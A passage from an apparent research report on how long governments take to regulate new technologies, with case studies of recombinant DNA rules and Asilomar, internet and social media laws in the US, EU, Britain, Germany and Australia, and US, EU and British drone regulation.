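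Johnson traces changes to the NIH Guidelines up to 1982. In July 1981 the NIH exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, from the Guidelines. David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, and Allen Campbell proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code. The advisory committee eventually voted 17–3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the Guidelines together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

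By then companies were preparing to sell products, and laboratory guidelines could not be used to determine whether a modified crop or drug was safe. In 1986, 12 years after the Berg letter, the government responded with the Coordinated Framework, which divided responsibility for biotechnology products among the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture, mainly under existing statutes. The agencies had difficulty coordinating, and Fredrickson reports that by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee meant to bring them together.

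Britain moved earlier on compulsory rules for laboratories. A working party under Lord Ashby reported to Parliament in January 1975, six months after the Berg letter and a month before Asilomar. It found that with precautions the hazards "need not cause public concern". From 1978, regulations under workplace-safety law required anyone planning such work to notify the authorities, whether or not it was publicly funded. The national rule lag was therefore about four years. The government could cover companies without a special statute because it already had authority over workplaces.

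The European Community was much slower. It adopted directives on the contained use of genetically modified organisms and on their release into the environment in April 1990, nearly 16 years after the Berg letter. Member states then had to write the directives into national law.

### Asilomar as a model of a fast response

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can deal with a danger before it arrives. The best evidence for this comes from July 1974 to February 1975. The researchers disclosed a possible hazard in their own work and asked their rivals to stop. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for an AI safety institute, finds that everyone did. Interim rules followed seven months later, far faster than any legislature examined here acted.

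But these scientists had unusual advantages. A few agencies, above all the NIH, paid for most of the research, so the NIH could turn the scientists' recommendations into conditions that nearly every laboratory had to accept. The field was also small, and its most eminent members led the effort. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies a small field and support from respected scientists as factors that make self-governance more likely, and finds only six cases somewhat comparable to AI development. The seven-month figure also excludes the 13 months between the Gordon Conference and the Berg letter, when scientists knew of the problem but had not yet asked anyone to stop.

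The organisers also narrowed the problem. Grace found that they deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and gave little thought to risks more than a few years away. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complains that they ignored commercial uses. That omission mattered because Congress tried and failed to cover commercial work in 1977 and 1978. The conference would probably have taken longer or ended without agreement if it had also had to settle these questions.

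The scientists also acted under government pressure. On the third evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold researchers liable for an accident and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise lists the prospect of government intervention among the conditions that encourage self-governance. Asilomar's speed is therefore partly evidence that a credible threat of legislation can hasten self-governance.

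No one knows whether the precautions would have worked, because the feared organisms never appeared. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed.

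## The internet and social media

Congress considered recombinant DNA bills for two years and passed none. When Americans became alarmed about internet pornography in 1995, Congress passed a law within months, but the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions the year after it took effect. Social media arrived a decade later, but rules for it took much longer, and regulators are still bringing some of their first cases.

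### A fast law that failed

In the summer of 1995 many Americans were hearing about the internet for the first time. Time magazine put "Cyberporn" on the cover of its 3 July issue. Its story relied on a study by an undergraduate, Marty Rimm, which specialists discredited within weeks. The Senate had already voted 84–16 for a proposal by Senator James Exon of Nebraska to keep indecent material away from children online. The proposal became the Communications Decency Act, part of a much larger telecommunications law that President Bill Clinton signed on 8 February 1996, seven months after the Time cover.

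The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send indecent material to someone under 18, or to display patently offensive material online where a minor could see it. Civil liberties groups sued on the day Clinton signed it, and a three-judge court blocked these provisions in June 1996. A year later, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court held that they violated the First Amendment. Most websites had no reliable way to tell a child from an adult, so keeping such material from children would also have kept it from adults, who had a right to see it. The Court left the ban on obscenity in place because the Constitution does not protect obscenity.

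Haste contributed to the law's defeat, because members of Congress had added the provisions as amendments without hearings on the particular problems they raised, and the Court counted the lack of hearings and detailed findings against the law. Congress passed a narrower statute in 1998, but the courts blocked it, and it never took effect. In June 2025, the Supreme Court finally upheld a Texas law that made pornography sites check their visitors' ages.

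The rule lag for online pornography is therefore seven months or nearly thirty years, depending on whether a rule must survive in court to count. The longer figure is more useful for predicting when a company will have to change what it does. Laws on obscenity and child abuse images applied throughout.

### What Section 230 did to the lag

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act survived because nobody had challenged it, and it came to matter far more than the rest of the act. In May 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove this penalty on moderation. With some exceptions, it bars courts from treating a website as the publisher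 of what its users post, and it lets the site remove material in good faith without becoming liable. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection applied even after someone had told the service that a post was false.

Section 230 lengthened the American lag mainly by taking away authority that courts and states already had. The victim of an early plane crash could sue for negligence, but someone defamed on a social network could usually sue only the person who wrote the post. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, which limited early local rules like Connecticut's on flying and Cambridge's on DNA research. Companies grew very large under its protection and then had good reason to defend it, much as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

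Section 230 can't fully explain the American delay, however. Congress can amend it at any time, and did so in 2018 to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking. European law also protected hosts less. Under an EU directive of 2000, a host could lose its protection if it knew about illegal content and failed to remove it. The EU still took until 2022 to adopt a general law on online platforms.

Some of the delay was deliberate. In July 1997, days after the *Reno* ruling, the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. In *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, Rinehart (2024) describes the framework as the product of a bipartisan consensus and credits its restraint with helping American internet companies to flourish. Whether or not the restraint helped, federal policy for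 some years after 1997 was to leave the internet mostly alone, so a response lag measured across those years includes time when the government was not trying to respond.

### Children's privacy

The same government made an exception for children's data. In March 1996 an advocacy group, the Center for Media Education, reported that websites were using games and prizes to get personal information from children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, told Congress in June 1998 that 89% of the children's sites it had examined collected personal information from children. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October. The law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13.

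The FTC took a year to write the detailed rule, which applied from 21 April 2000. The law was enacted 31 months after the advocacy group's report, and the rule applied 49 months after it. Both figures probably overstate the lag, because the public may not have noticed the issue until some time after the report. The FTC had also used its older powers against deceptive business practices in August 1998, against GeoCities, a popular host of personal web pages, for misleading users about what it did with their data.

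COPPA has lasted, unlike the indecency provisions. It regulates what businesses collect more than what people may say, which makes it easier to defend under the First Amendment. Congress also gave enforcement to an agency that already had investigators and lawyers. COPPA is the main reason most social networks set their minimum age at 13.

### Four starting dates for social media

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006 and had about 350 million users by the end of 2009. Public alarm came later, in several waves. After the US election of November 2016, people blamed social networks for spreading false stories and Russian propaganda. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook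 documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

Three European laws provide end dates for measuring the lag. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Parliament passed it in June 2017, and its complaint-handling duties applied from January 2018. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The EU adopted it in October 2022 and applied it to the largest platforms from August 2023 and to the rest from February 2024. Britain's Online Safety Act of October 2023 imposes duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The first of these duties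 came into force in March 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025).

The table gives the lag in years from each start date to the day each law began to apply. A minus sign means the law came first.

| Law and date of application | From Facebook's opening, September 2006 | From the US election, November 2016 | From Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | From the Facebook documents, September 2021 |
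|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG, January 2018 | 11.3 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms, August 2023 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Digital Services Act, in full, February 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Online Safety Act, March 2025 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The first column best fits the meaning of public salience, which requires attention but not alarm. A count of newspaper stories would probably put the start between 2006 and 2009, when coverage of Facebook was already heavy and mostly positive. Starting at the end of 2009 reduces each figure in that column by a little over three years. Across this range of start dates, the rule lag was between 8 and 11 years in Germany, about 14 to 17 in the EU and 15 to 18.5 in Britain.

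The short figures on the right are misleading. Haugen's documents can't have prompted the Digital Services Act, because the European Commission had proposed it nine months before they appeared. The American election is also a poor starting point for measuring Germany's response. German politicians were already worried in 2015 about online abuse of refugees, and that September the justice minister set up a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter. In December the companies promised to review most reported posts within 24 hours. When tests in early 2017 found that Facebook was deleting only 39% of the illegal posts that users reported, and Twitter 1%, the minister proposed a law. The binding duty came a little over two years after the task force was set up, and more than a year of that time was spent finding out whether voluntary commitments would work.

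Britain took far longer. The government published a green paper, its first consultation on the idea, in October 2017 and introduced a bill 53 months later, in March 2022. Parliament took 19 months to pass it, and the regulator needed 17 more to prepare codes and guidance before the first duties applied. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom’s online safety preparedness efforts hobbled by government* describes repeated delays and changes of scope after the government published firmer proposals in April 2019. An estimate that starts when a legislature receives a bill would leave out more than half of this lag.

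Authorities could use older laws while they waited for new ones. Seven months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, the British data protection regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under a 1998 statute. In July 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating a 2012 privacy order. European regulators later applied data protection law to ChatGPT. But privacy laws are of limited use against a platform that promotes harmful videos to children, so these cases addressed only part of the public's concerns.

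### Australia's two fast laws

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Australia's Parliament passed a law on "abhorrent violent material" on 4 April, and it took effect on 6 April, 22 days after the attack. A company that failed to remove such material quickly could be fined A$10.5 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever was greater.

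Several things made this speed possible. The content was unmistakable, and almost nobody defended it. The government could add the offences to an existing criminal code, and Australia had had an online safety regulator since 2015. An election was also close, and the bill passed both houses in the last two sitting days before it. Technology companies and lawyers complained that they had hardly been consulted. The case shows how quickly a legislature can create a narrow offence after a disaster, a much smaller job than writing general platform regulation.

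The second law bars children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social networks. The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, and a Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment. Parliament passed it on 29 November, and it applied from 10 December 2025, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and neither children nor parents face penalties.

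If the lag is measured from the mass adoption of social media, though, Australia took 16 to 19 years, about as long as Britain. Its Parliament acted quickly only after the government had decided what it wanted. The regulator, eSafety, has said that the law is "unwinding 20 years of social media entrenchment", which is close to a description of Collingridge's dilemma.

On 3 November 2026 Australia's High Court began hearing two constitutional challenges to the age limit, one from a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project and the other from Reddit. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the group relies on a freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. If either challenge succeeds, the age limit could be struck down, as the indecency provisions of 1996 were.

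### Whether the ban keeps children off social media

Early evidence suggests that the ban has reduced the number of accounts children hold but has had less effect on how many children use social media. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). This figure does not measure how many children lost access, because many children had several accounts and some accounts were inactive.

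In a survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026, 49.7% said that their child, aged 8 to 15, had an account on at least one platform before the ban, and 31.3% said the child had one afterwards. But among parents whose child had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, about seven in ten said the child still had the account. The most common reason was that the platform had not yet asked the child's age. At that stage, the way platforms applied the law seems to have been a bigger problem than children getting around it.

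A larger study follows more than 4,000 children and their families. eSafety reports that after three months the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with accounts had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about a fifth, compared with more than a third in the parents' survey. The two studies covered different ages, and parents' answers may be too optimistic, since the larger study found that parents had become less aware of what their children were doing online.

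Use fell less than account ownership. Eight in ten young people were still on social media after three months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Some of this use is lawful, because the Act bans accounts and children can watch many videos without one. In a British Medical Journal study cited by ABC News, 85% of participants aged 12 to 17 still used the restricted platforms, though 16- and 17-year-olds are allowed to. Teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point, according to data published in August and reported in Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

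Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts it judged to belong to under-16s, and argues that app stores or operating systems should check ages instead. Google and Apple have since begun offering tools that let parents share a child's age range with apps. These tools may eventually do more than the account removals, but they arrived months after the law began to apply.

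### From the rule to the first penalty

The date of a regulator's first penalty roughly indicates when it became able to enforce a law. The date can be too early, because a regulator may fine an easy target long before it can handle a large company, or too late, because it may choose to negotiate first.

| Law | Applied from | First penalty | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | April 2000 | April 2001, three websites, $100,000 in total | 12 months |
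| NetzDG | January 2018 | July 2019, Facebook, €2 million | 18 months |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 | December 2025, X, €120 million | 27 months |
| Online Safety Act | March 2025 | October 2025, 4chan, £20,000 | 7 months |
| Australian age limit | December 2025 | none by 20 October 2026 | more than 10 months |

Britain has the shortest interval, and the reason is probably that its regulator, Ofcom, had begun preparing long before the law passed. Ministers chose Ofcom, which already oversaw broadcasting and telecoms, in 2020. By the summer of 2023, months before the Act became law, it had recruited 346 people for online safety work and needed more than 100 others, according to Civil Service World. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) gives Ofcom's estimate of the total cost up to the spring of 2025 as £169 million. A minister told Parliament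 that about 550 full-time staff were working in the online safety directorate in 2025–26, as Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025) records. (An official figure of 189 posts for 2023–24 does not mean that Ofcom shrank, since it leaves out online safety staff in the legal, enforcement and research teams.)

Even 550 people are few for the number of services the Act covers. *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act*, from CADE Project, gives Ofcom's estimate as more than 100,000, or about 180 for each member of staff. In the Act's first 18 months in force, Ofcom investigated more than 100 platforms and fined ten providers a total of just over £6 million. Most of that total was imposed on companies that are based abroad or whose location is unknown, so it may be hard to collect. Linklaters (2026) reports that Ofcom still planned to apply for a court order over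 one suicide forum after a £950,000 fine.

Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) mentions an implementation plan with milestones up to May 2027. Counting from Cambridge Analytica, Britain's rule lag is seven years. Its capacity lag is about seven and a half years if it ends with the first fine, and more than nine if it ends when Ofcom finishes putting the Act into operation.

Australia had a regulator with ten years' experience when its age limit took effect, but that was not enough for quick enforcement, because the regulator has to prove in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps. "We do not have a fine-issuing button", the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told senators in eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. The regulator had just finished a three-year case against X (formerly Twitter), winning a penalty of A$650,000 over the company's failure to answer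 questions about child abuse material. X has also started six cases against the regulator, according to The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*.

eSafety opened investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of 2026. The government then proposed to double the maximum penalty and let the regulator demand more evidence from companies, as Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law* reports. By October the communications minister was saying that the Commissioner was using her new powers to prepare a Federal Court case against all five services, but had not filed it, according to Stanciuc. What the regulator had lacked was partly legal power, which more staff could not have supplied.

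The European Commission, like Ofcom, can impose fines itself, but it still took two years to get from opening formal proceedings against X to the €120 million fine that Slaughter and May report. Cases against large companies seem to take years wherever they are brought, so anyone planning around a new rule should allow for that delay even if the rule arrives on time.

### What the United States has passed

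Federal law on social media remains limited in late 2026. Apart from COPPA and the 2018 amendment to Section 230, the most important measures are a 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The TikTok law concerns who owns a platform more than how it treats its users. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026 the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces.

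Congress passed the Take It Down Act fairly quickly. AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely in January 2024. Publishing such images without consent became a crime under the Act 16 months after that, and the Act's requirements for platforms took effect after 28 months. As with Australia's violent-material law, the harm was easy to define and almost no politician wanted to defend it. Counting from January 2024 may understate the delay, though, since women had been complaining about non-consensual images for more than a decade.

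Congress has had much more trouble imposing a duty of care, a general obligation on platforms to guard against harm to young users. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, five months after the first Facebook documents appeared, and the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care, which senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's bill on 5 August, and Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, notes that the two chambers would have to settle their differences. The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 stalled in a similar way.

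As of August, Congress had not passed a general federal law on children's online safety, so this case is right-censored. The lag was at least five years from the Facebook documents, give or take a month, and at least 16 years from the end of 2009. State governments have provided some remedy by passing their own laws and taking companies to court. Inman Grant's statement cites a case that New Mexico won against Meta after an investigation that began in 2023.

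### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (December 2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that this record makes the next technology harder to regulate. They adapt the term "technical debt", which programmers use for the future cost of hasty shortcuts. A government takes on regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology. The debt grows because technologies build on one another. Developers train AI models on data from the web and social media and distribute them through search engines and app stores, and Ramzanali and Lenhart say that the United States never dealt with the problems in those markets. They want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety, competition and data protection.

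Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that Congress rarely needs to write a new law for a new technology because existing statutes usually fit. Nuclear weapons were an exception, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Pressure from users, journalists and investors can also work faster than legislation. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a feature that told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition against it, and within weeks Facebook let users turn it off.

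Her argument works well for copyright and fraud but much less well for social media. She cites the Communications Decency Act as an old law that has proved more resilient than its alternatives, but the surviving part that matters here is Section 230, which mostly protects platforms from liability. An old law shortens the wait for protection when it restrains a new technology, but Section 230 shields platforms and so lengthens the wait. Users could also see Beacon, and they disliked it. They are much less likely to organise against a feature that they enjoy or whose effects they can't observe.

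The debt metaphor shares a weakness with Ogburn's cultural lag. Nobody can measure the debt without first deciding which laws should have existed, and people who agree with the policy of 1997 would say there was no debt. The cases do support a narrower version of the claim, about institutions. Britain could assign online safety to Ofcom in 2020, and Australia could give its age limit to an office that dated from 2015, so neither had to build a new regulator after passing a law. Congress could likewise rely on the FTC to enforce COPPA in 1998. The FTC remains the main federal enforcer for social media, but Congress has not given it a general duty of care to enforce. A company that expects Congress to act on a new online harm should allow time for lawmakers to settle who will enforce the law as well as what it will require.

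## Drones

The FAA already controlled American airspace, so Congress did not have to choose a regulator for drones. Federal law defines an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air. It requires owners to register their aircraft and have them certified as airworthy, and pilots to hold a licence. Binding rules therefore covered small drones from the day shops began to sell them, whereas the first aeroplanes had gone nearly nineteen years without federal licensing. The FAA still needed years to write rules that suited drones, and by December 2026 it had not finished.

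The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explains why the old rules did not suit drones. A 1968 regulation required pilots to watch for other aircraft from the cockpit, which is impossible for a drone pilot on the ground. Anyone paid to photograph a roof by drone needed a commercial pilot's licence, which took at least 250 hours of flying, mostly irrelevant to drones. The existing rules came close to banning commercial use, while hobbyists, whom the FAA had long left alone, could fly more or less as they liked.

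The FAA also had to defend its authority over drones. It tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for a filming flight over the University of Virginia, but in March 2014 a judge ruled that Pirker's small foam drone was a model and not legally an aircraft. The FAA's authority remained uncertain for eight months, until the National Transportation Safety Board reversed the ruling that November.

### Three starting dates

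In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone that could carry a small camera and cost less than $700. On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos said on American television that Amazon planned to deliver parcels by drone. On 26 January 2015 a small drone crashed on the White House grounds.

December 2013 is the best provisional start date because Amazon's drone delivery plan made civilian drones a national story that month. Few people had bought a camera drone in early 2013, and a search for "drone" in that year's newspapers would mostly find stories about military strikes. The White House crash came too late, because by then the public knew about drones and pilots were complaining about them. The FAA received no reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in January 2014 but 41 that October, according to its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned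 Aircraft* (2015).

The table gives the American lags in calendar months.

| Response | From the Phantom, January 2013 | From Amazon's plan, December 2013 | From the White House crash, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA Modernization and Reform Act, February 2012 | −11 | −22 | −35 |
| First exemptions for commercial flights, September 2014 | 20 | 9 | −4 |
| Registration of small drones, December 2015 | 35 | 24 | 11 |
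| Part 107, the general rule for small drones, August 2016 | 43 | 32 | 19 |
| Remote ID, final rule published, January 2021 | 96 | 85 | 72 |
| Remote ID, duty on pilots, September 2023 | 128 | 117 | 104 |
| Remote ID, full enforcement, March 2024 | 134 | 123 | 110 |
| Rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight | more than 167 | more than 156 | more than 143 |

### Registration by interim rule

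On 19 October 2015 the government announced that drone owners would have to register. The rule took effect nine weeks later, on 21 December. It applied to drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds, and owners could register online for $5. Anyone who had already flown a model aircraft had until 19 February 2016 to register.

American agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before making it final. The FAA skipped this step by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. The law allows this for "good cause", and the FAA argued that waiting would be dangerous. Reports of potentially unsafe drone flights had risen from 238 in 2014 to 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. In June a drone had forced firefighting aircraft to land during a large California wildfire. The agency expected Americans to buy 1.6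 million drones for recreation in 2015, half of them in the last three months of the year.

Demand for drones had surprised the government. In December 2014, an official testifying for the Transportation Department's inspector general cited an FAA forecast of roughly 7,500 active drones within five years (Hampton 2014). A year later, the FAA expected businesses alone to buy 600,000 in 2016, assuming few restrictions on their use.

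The FAA could issue the rule quickly because the statute already required every aircraft owner to register, and the agency only had to replace its paper forms with a website. But people on the ground can't read a drone's registration number while it is flying, so the register mainly helped investigators who had recovered the drone.

The FAA's registration rule also conflicted with Section 336 of the 2012 Act, which barred the agency from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if a hobbyist flew it under a national club's safety guidelines and met a few other conditions. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, sued. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the rule for model aircraft on 19 May 2017. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered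 by then, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*.

Congress restored the rule that December, less than seven months after the ruling. Taylor also challenged Part 107 and lost. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Garland (2018) explains that Part 107 repeated the exemption for hobbyists, whereas the registration rule had imposed new duties on them. The registration rule failed because the FAA had exceeded its powers, so a longer comment period would have saved it only if the comments had persuaded the agency to leave hobbyists out.

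### Why the general rule took until 2016

The FAA had been trying to fit small drones into its system since 2008. In February 2012 Congress ordered a plan for the "safe integration" of civil drones by 30 September 2015, along with a separate rule for small drones. That rule, Part 107, took effect eleven months after the integration deadline. It let people fly drones under 55 pounds for work, usually below 400 feet, in daylight and within sight of the operator. Operators had to pass a written test instead of holding a conventional pilot's licence, and their drones did not need a certificate of airworthiness.

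Privacy concerns caused some of the delay. The Act required the FAA to set up six test ranges within 180 days, but the agency consulted first on what the drones might record and did not name the sites until December 2013. This delay may have had little effect on Part 107, which the FAA says it based on public comments and on its experience of approving individual flights. The agency left privacy out of the rule, and the Commerce Department instead asked companies and campaigners to agree on voluntary guidelines, which appeared in May 2016. Privacy concerns thus produced no binding federal rules, although several states restricted police use of drones.

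The 2012 Act also let the government approve low-risk flights before Part 107 was ready, so businesses did not have to wait for the general rule. Film companies received the first exemptions in September 2014. More than 5,500 operators eventually got one, according to FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Companies able to prepare an application waited nine months or a little more after Amazon's announcement, while everyone else waited 32 months.

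### A decade to identify drones in flight

Remote ID is a radio signal that works like a number plate. The drone broadcasts an identifying number, its position and its operator's position, so that police can find whoever is flying it. Congress called for technical standards and rules in July 2016, and the FAA began full enforcement on 16 March 2024.

Full enforcement came 123 months after Amazon's announcement. The first 58 months passed before Congress repealed the hobbyist exemption in October 2018. The FAA could study the technology during that time, but a system that left out most hobbyists would have missed a large share of drones. Writing the rule then took 27 months. The last 38 months came after the final rule was published, so counting only to publication would leave out almost a third of the lag.

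In December 2019, the FAA proposed that most drones send identifying details over the internet as well as by radio. The proposal drew about 53,000 comments, many from recreational flyers. The FAA admitted that it had not foreseen many of the technical problems and dropped the internet requirement, which helped cut the rule's estimated ten-year net cost from $582 million to $227 million. The slow procedure improved this rule, but the interim registration rule took effect without going through it.

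Manufacturers then needed an approved way to meet the requirements. According to AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, the FAA published the accepted technical standard in August 2022, a month before the deadline for manufacturers. The courts delayed Remote ID less than they had delayed registration. In July 2022 the same appeals court rejected a claim that Remote ID was an unconstitutional search.

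Pilots had to comply with the Remote ID rule from 16 September 2023, but the FAA relaxed enforcement for six months. *Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* attributes this to shortages and high prices of the add-on transmitters that older drones needed, and to the agency's slow approval of sites where people could fly without one. The FAA (2024) warned that after the six months, pilots who did not comply could face fines or lose their certificates. Building the capacity to use Remote ID took even longer. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2024 that many police forces knew little about it and that the FAA was still building a system to give them drone owners' details.

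### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Delivery companies and pipeline inspectors want to fly drones farther than the operator can see. They still generally need special permission to do this, because the FAA's Part 107 requires the operator or an observer to keep the drone in sight. The agency's proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* lists emergency services, farmers and infrastructure companies among the rule's expected beneficiaries.

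In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose its Part 108 drone rule and 16 months after publication to finish it. The agency published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, so the final rule was due by 7 December 2026. The FAA missed that deadline too, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on the morning of 8 December. President Trump had separately ordered the FAA to finish by 1 February 2026.

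The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. The proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a drone in some circumstances. Private pilots' groups object, and the FAA reopened the question for comment in January 2026. DroneXL (2026) attributes the missed February date to this dispute. That is plausible, but the dispute cannot easily explain why the proposal itself was so late, since the public had not seen the clause before the proposal was published.

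### Europe and Gatwick

The European Union started with less power over drones than the FAA. Until September 2018, it left drones of 150 kilograms or less to its member states, some of which moved early. France, for example, adopted drone rules in April 2012. The European Commission adopted common rules in May 2019, eight months after the EU gained authority over all civil drones, but the EU's aviation safety agency had been drafting them since 2015.

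The EU's rules applied from 31 December 2020, seven years after Amazon's announcement and six months later than planned because of the pandemic. They regulate flights according to risk. Flying a light drone within sight needs no prior permission, while riskier flights, including most beyond the operator's sight, need an authorisation or a declaration that they follow a standard procedure. This gave the EU a general route for longer flights while the United States was still issuing waivers, although European operators often had to apply case by case too. Remote identification became compulsory for most new drones above 250 grams in January 2024, two months before the United States began fully enforcing its own requirement. The EU and the United States both took about ten years, which suggests that the hobbyist exemption was not the only obstacle and that developing the technology would have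 taken much of that time anyway.

Britain's best-known drone incident began on the evening of 19 December 2018, when reported sightings closed Gatwick Airport. The disruption lasted until 21 December and affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. On 13 March 2019, 12 weeks after the first reported sighting, the government enlarged the area around airports where people needed permission to fly drones.

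This was a quick change to an existing rule. Flying a drone within a kilometre of an airport without permission had already been an offence since July 2018, and anyone who endangered an aircraft could go to prison for five years. Gatwick lacked a way to find and stop a drone, so the army had to bring equipment. By early January 2019 the airport had spent about £5 million on equipment of its own. Police never identified a culprit and closed the case in September 2019.

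The British government was already planning two of its later drone measures before Gatwick closed. Drone owners had to register from November 2019, a date ministers had set seven months before the closure. New police powers to make people land drones and to search for them did not become law until April 2021, 28 months after the closure. The government's first bill for these powers lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2019 election.

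### Statutory deadlines and interim rules

Congress repeatedly set deadlines for the FAA, and the table shows five from the 2012 and 2024 laws. The small-drone deadline includes the full year the government had to send Congress its plan, plus the 18 months the Act gave it to finish the rule.

| Task | Due | Done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up six test ranges | August 2012 | December 2013, sites named | 16 months |
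| Decide which drones could fly before the general rule | August 2012 | September 2014, first exemptions | 25 months |
| Publish the small-drone rule | August 2014 | June 2016 | 22 months |
| Propose the rule for flights beyond sight | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months |
| Publish that rule in final form | December 2026 | not by 8 December 2026 | not yet known |

The broader goal of integrating civil drones by September 2015 is more than 11 years overdue, and the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes it as work in progress. Neither law penalised the agency for missing a deadline or supplied a rule that would take effect automatically if it did. The deadlines may still have hurried the FAA, since nobody knows how long it would have taken without them. A reasonable forecast for a similar rule would treat the statutory date as the earliest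 likely one and allow another one to two years, though that margin comes from four completed tasks at a single agency.

Congress set no comparable deadline for registration, which still arrived faster than any of these rules. An interim rule let the FAA act before people began flying the drones sold for Christmas, but only because the agency already had a registration statute, growing evidence of danger and a simple remedy. The same procedure could not have produced Remote ID in nine weeks, because the technical standard did not exist. A single exemption undid the registration rule for most hobbyists within 17 months, so a company expecting an interim rule on a new technology has reason to check that the agency has power over the people who will use it.

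## Responses to disasters, and technologies without one

The FAA could register drones within nine weeks because it already had a registration statute. Four well-known American responses to sudden shocks also look quick, but in each case someone had done part of the work beforehand.

| Shock | Response | Lag | What already existed | Its age at the time of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
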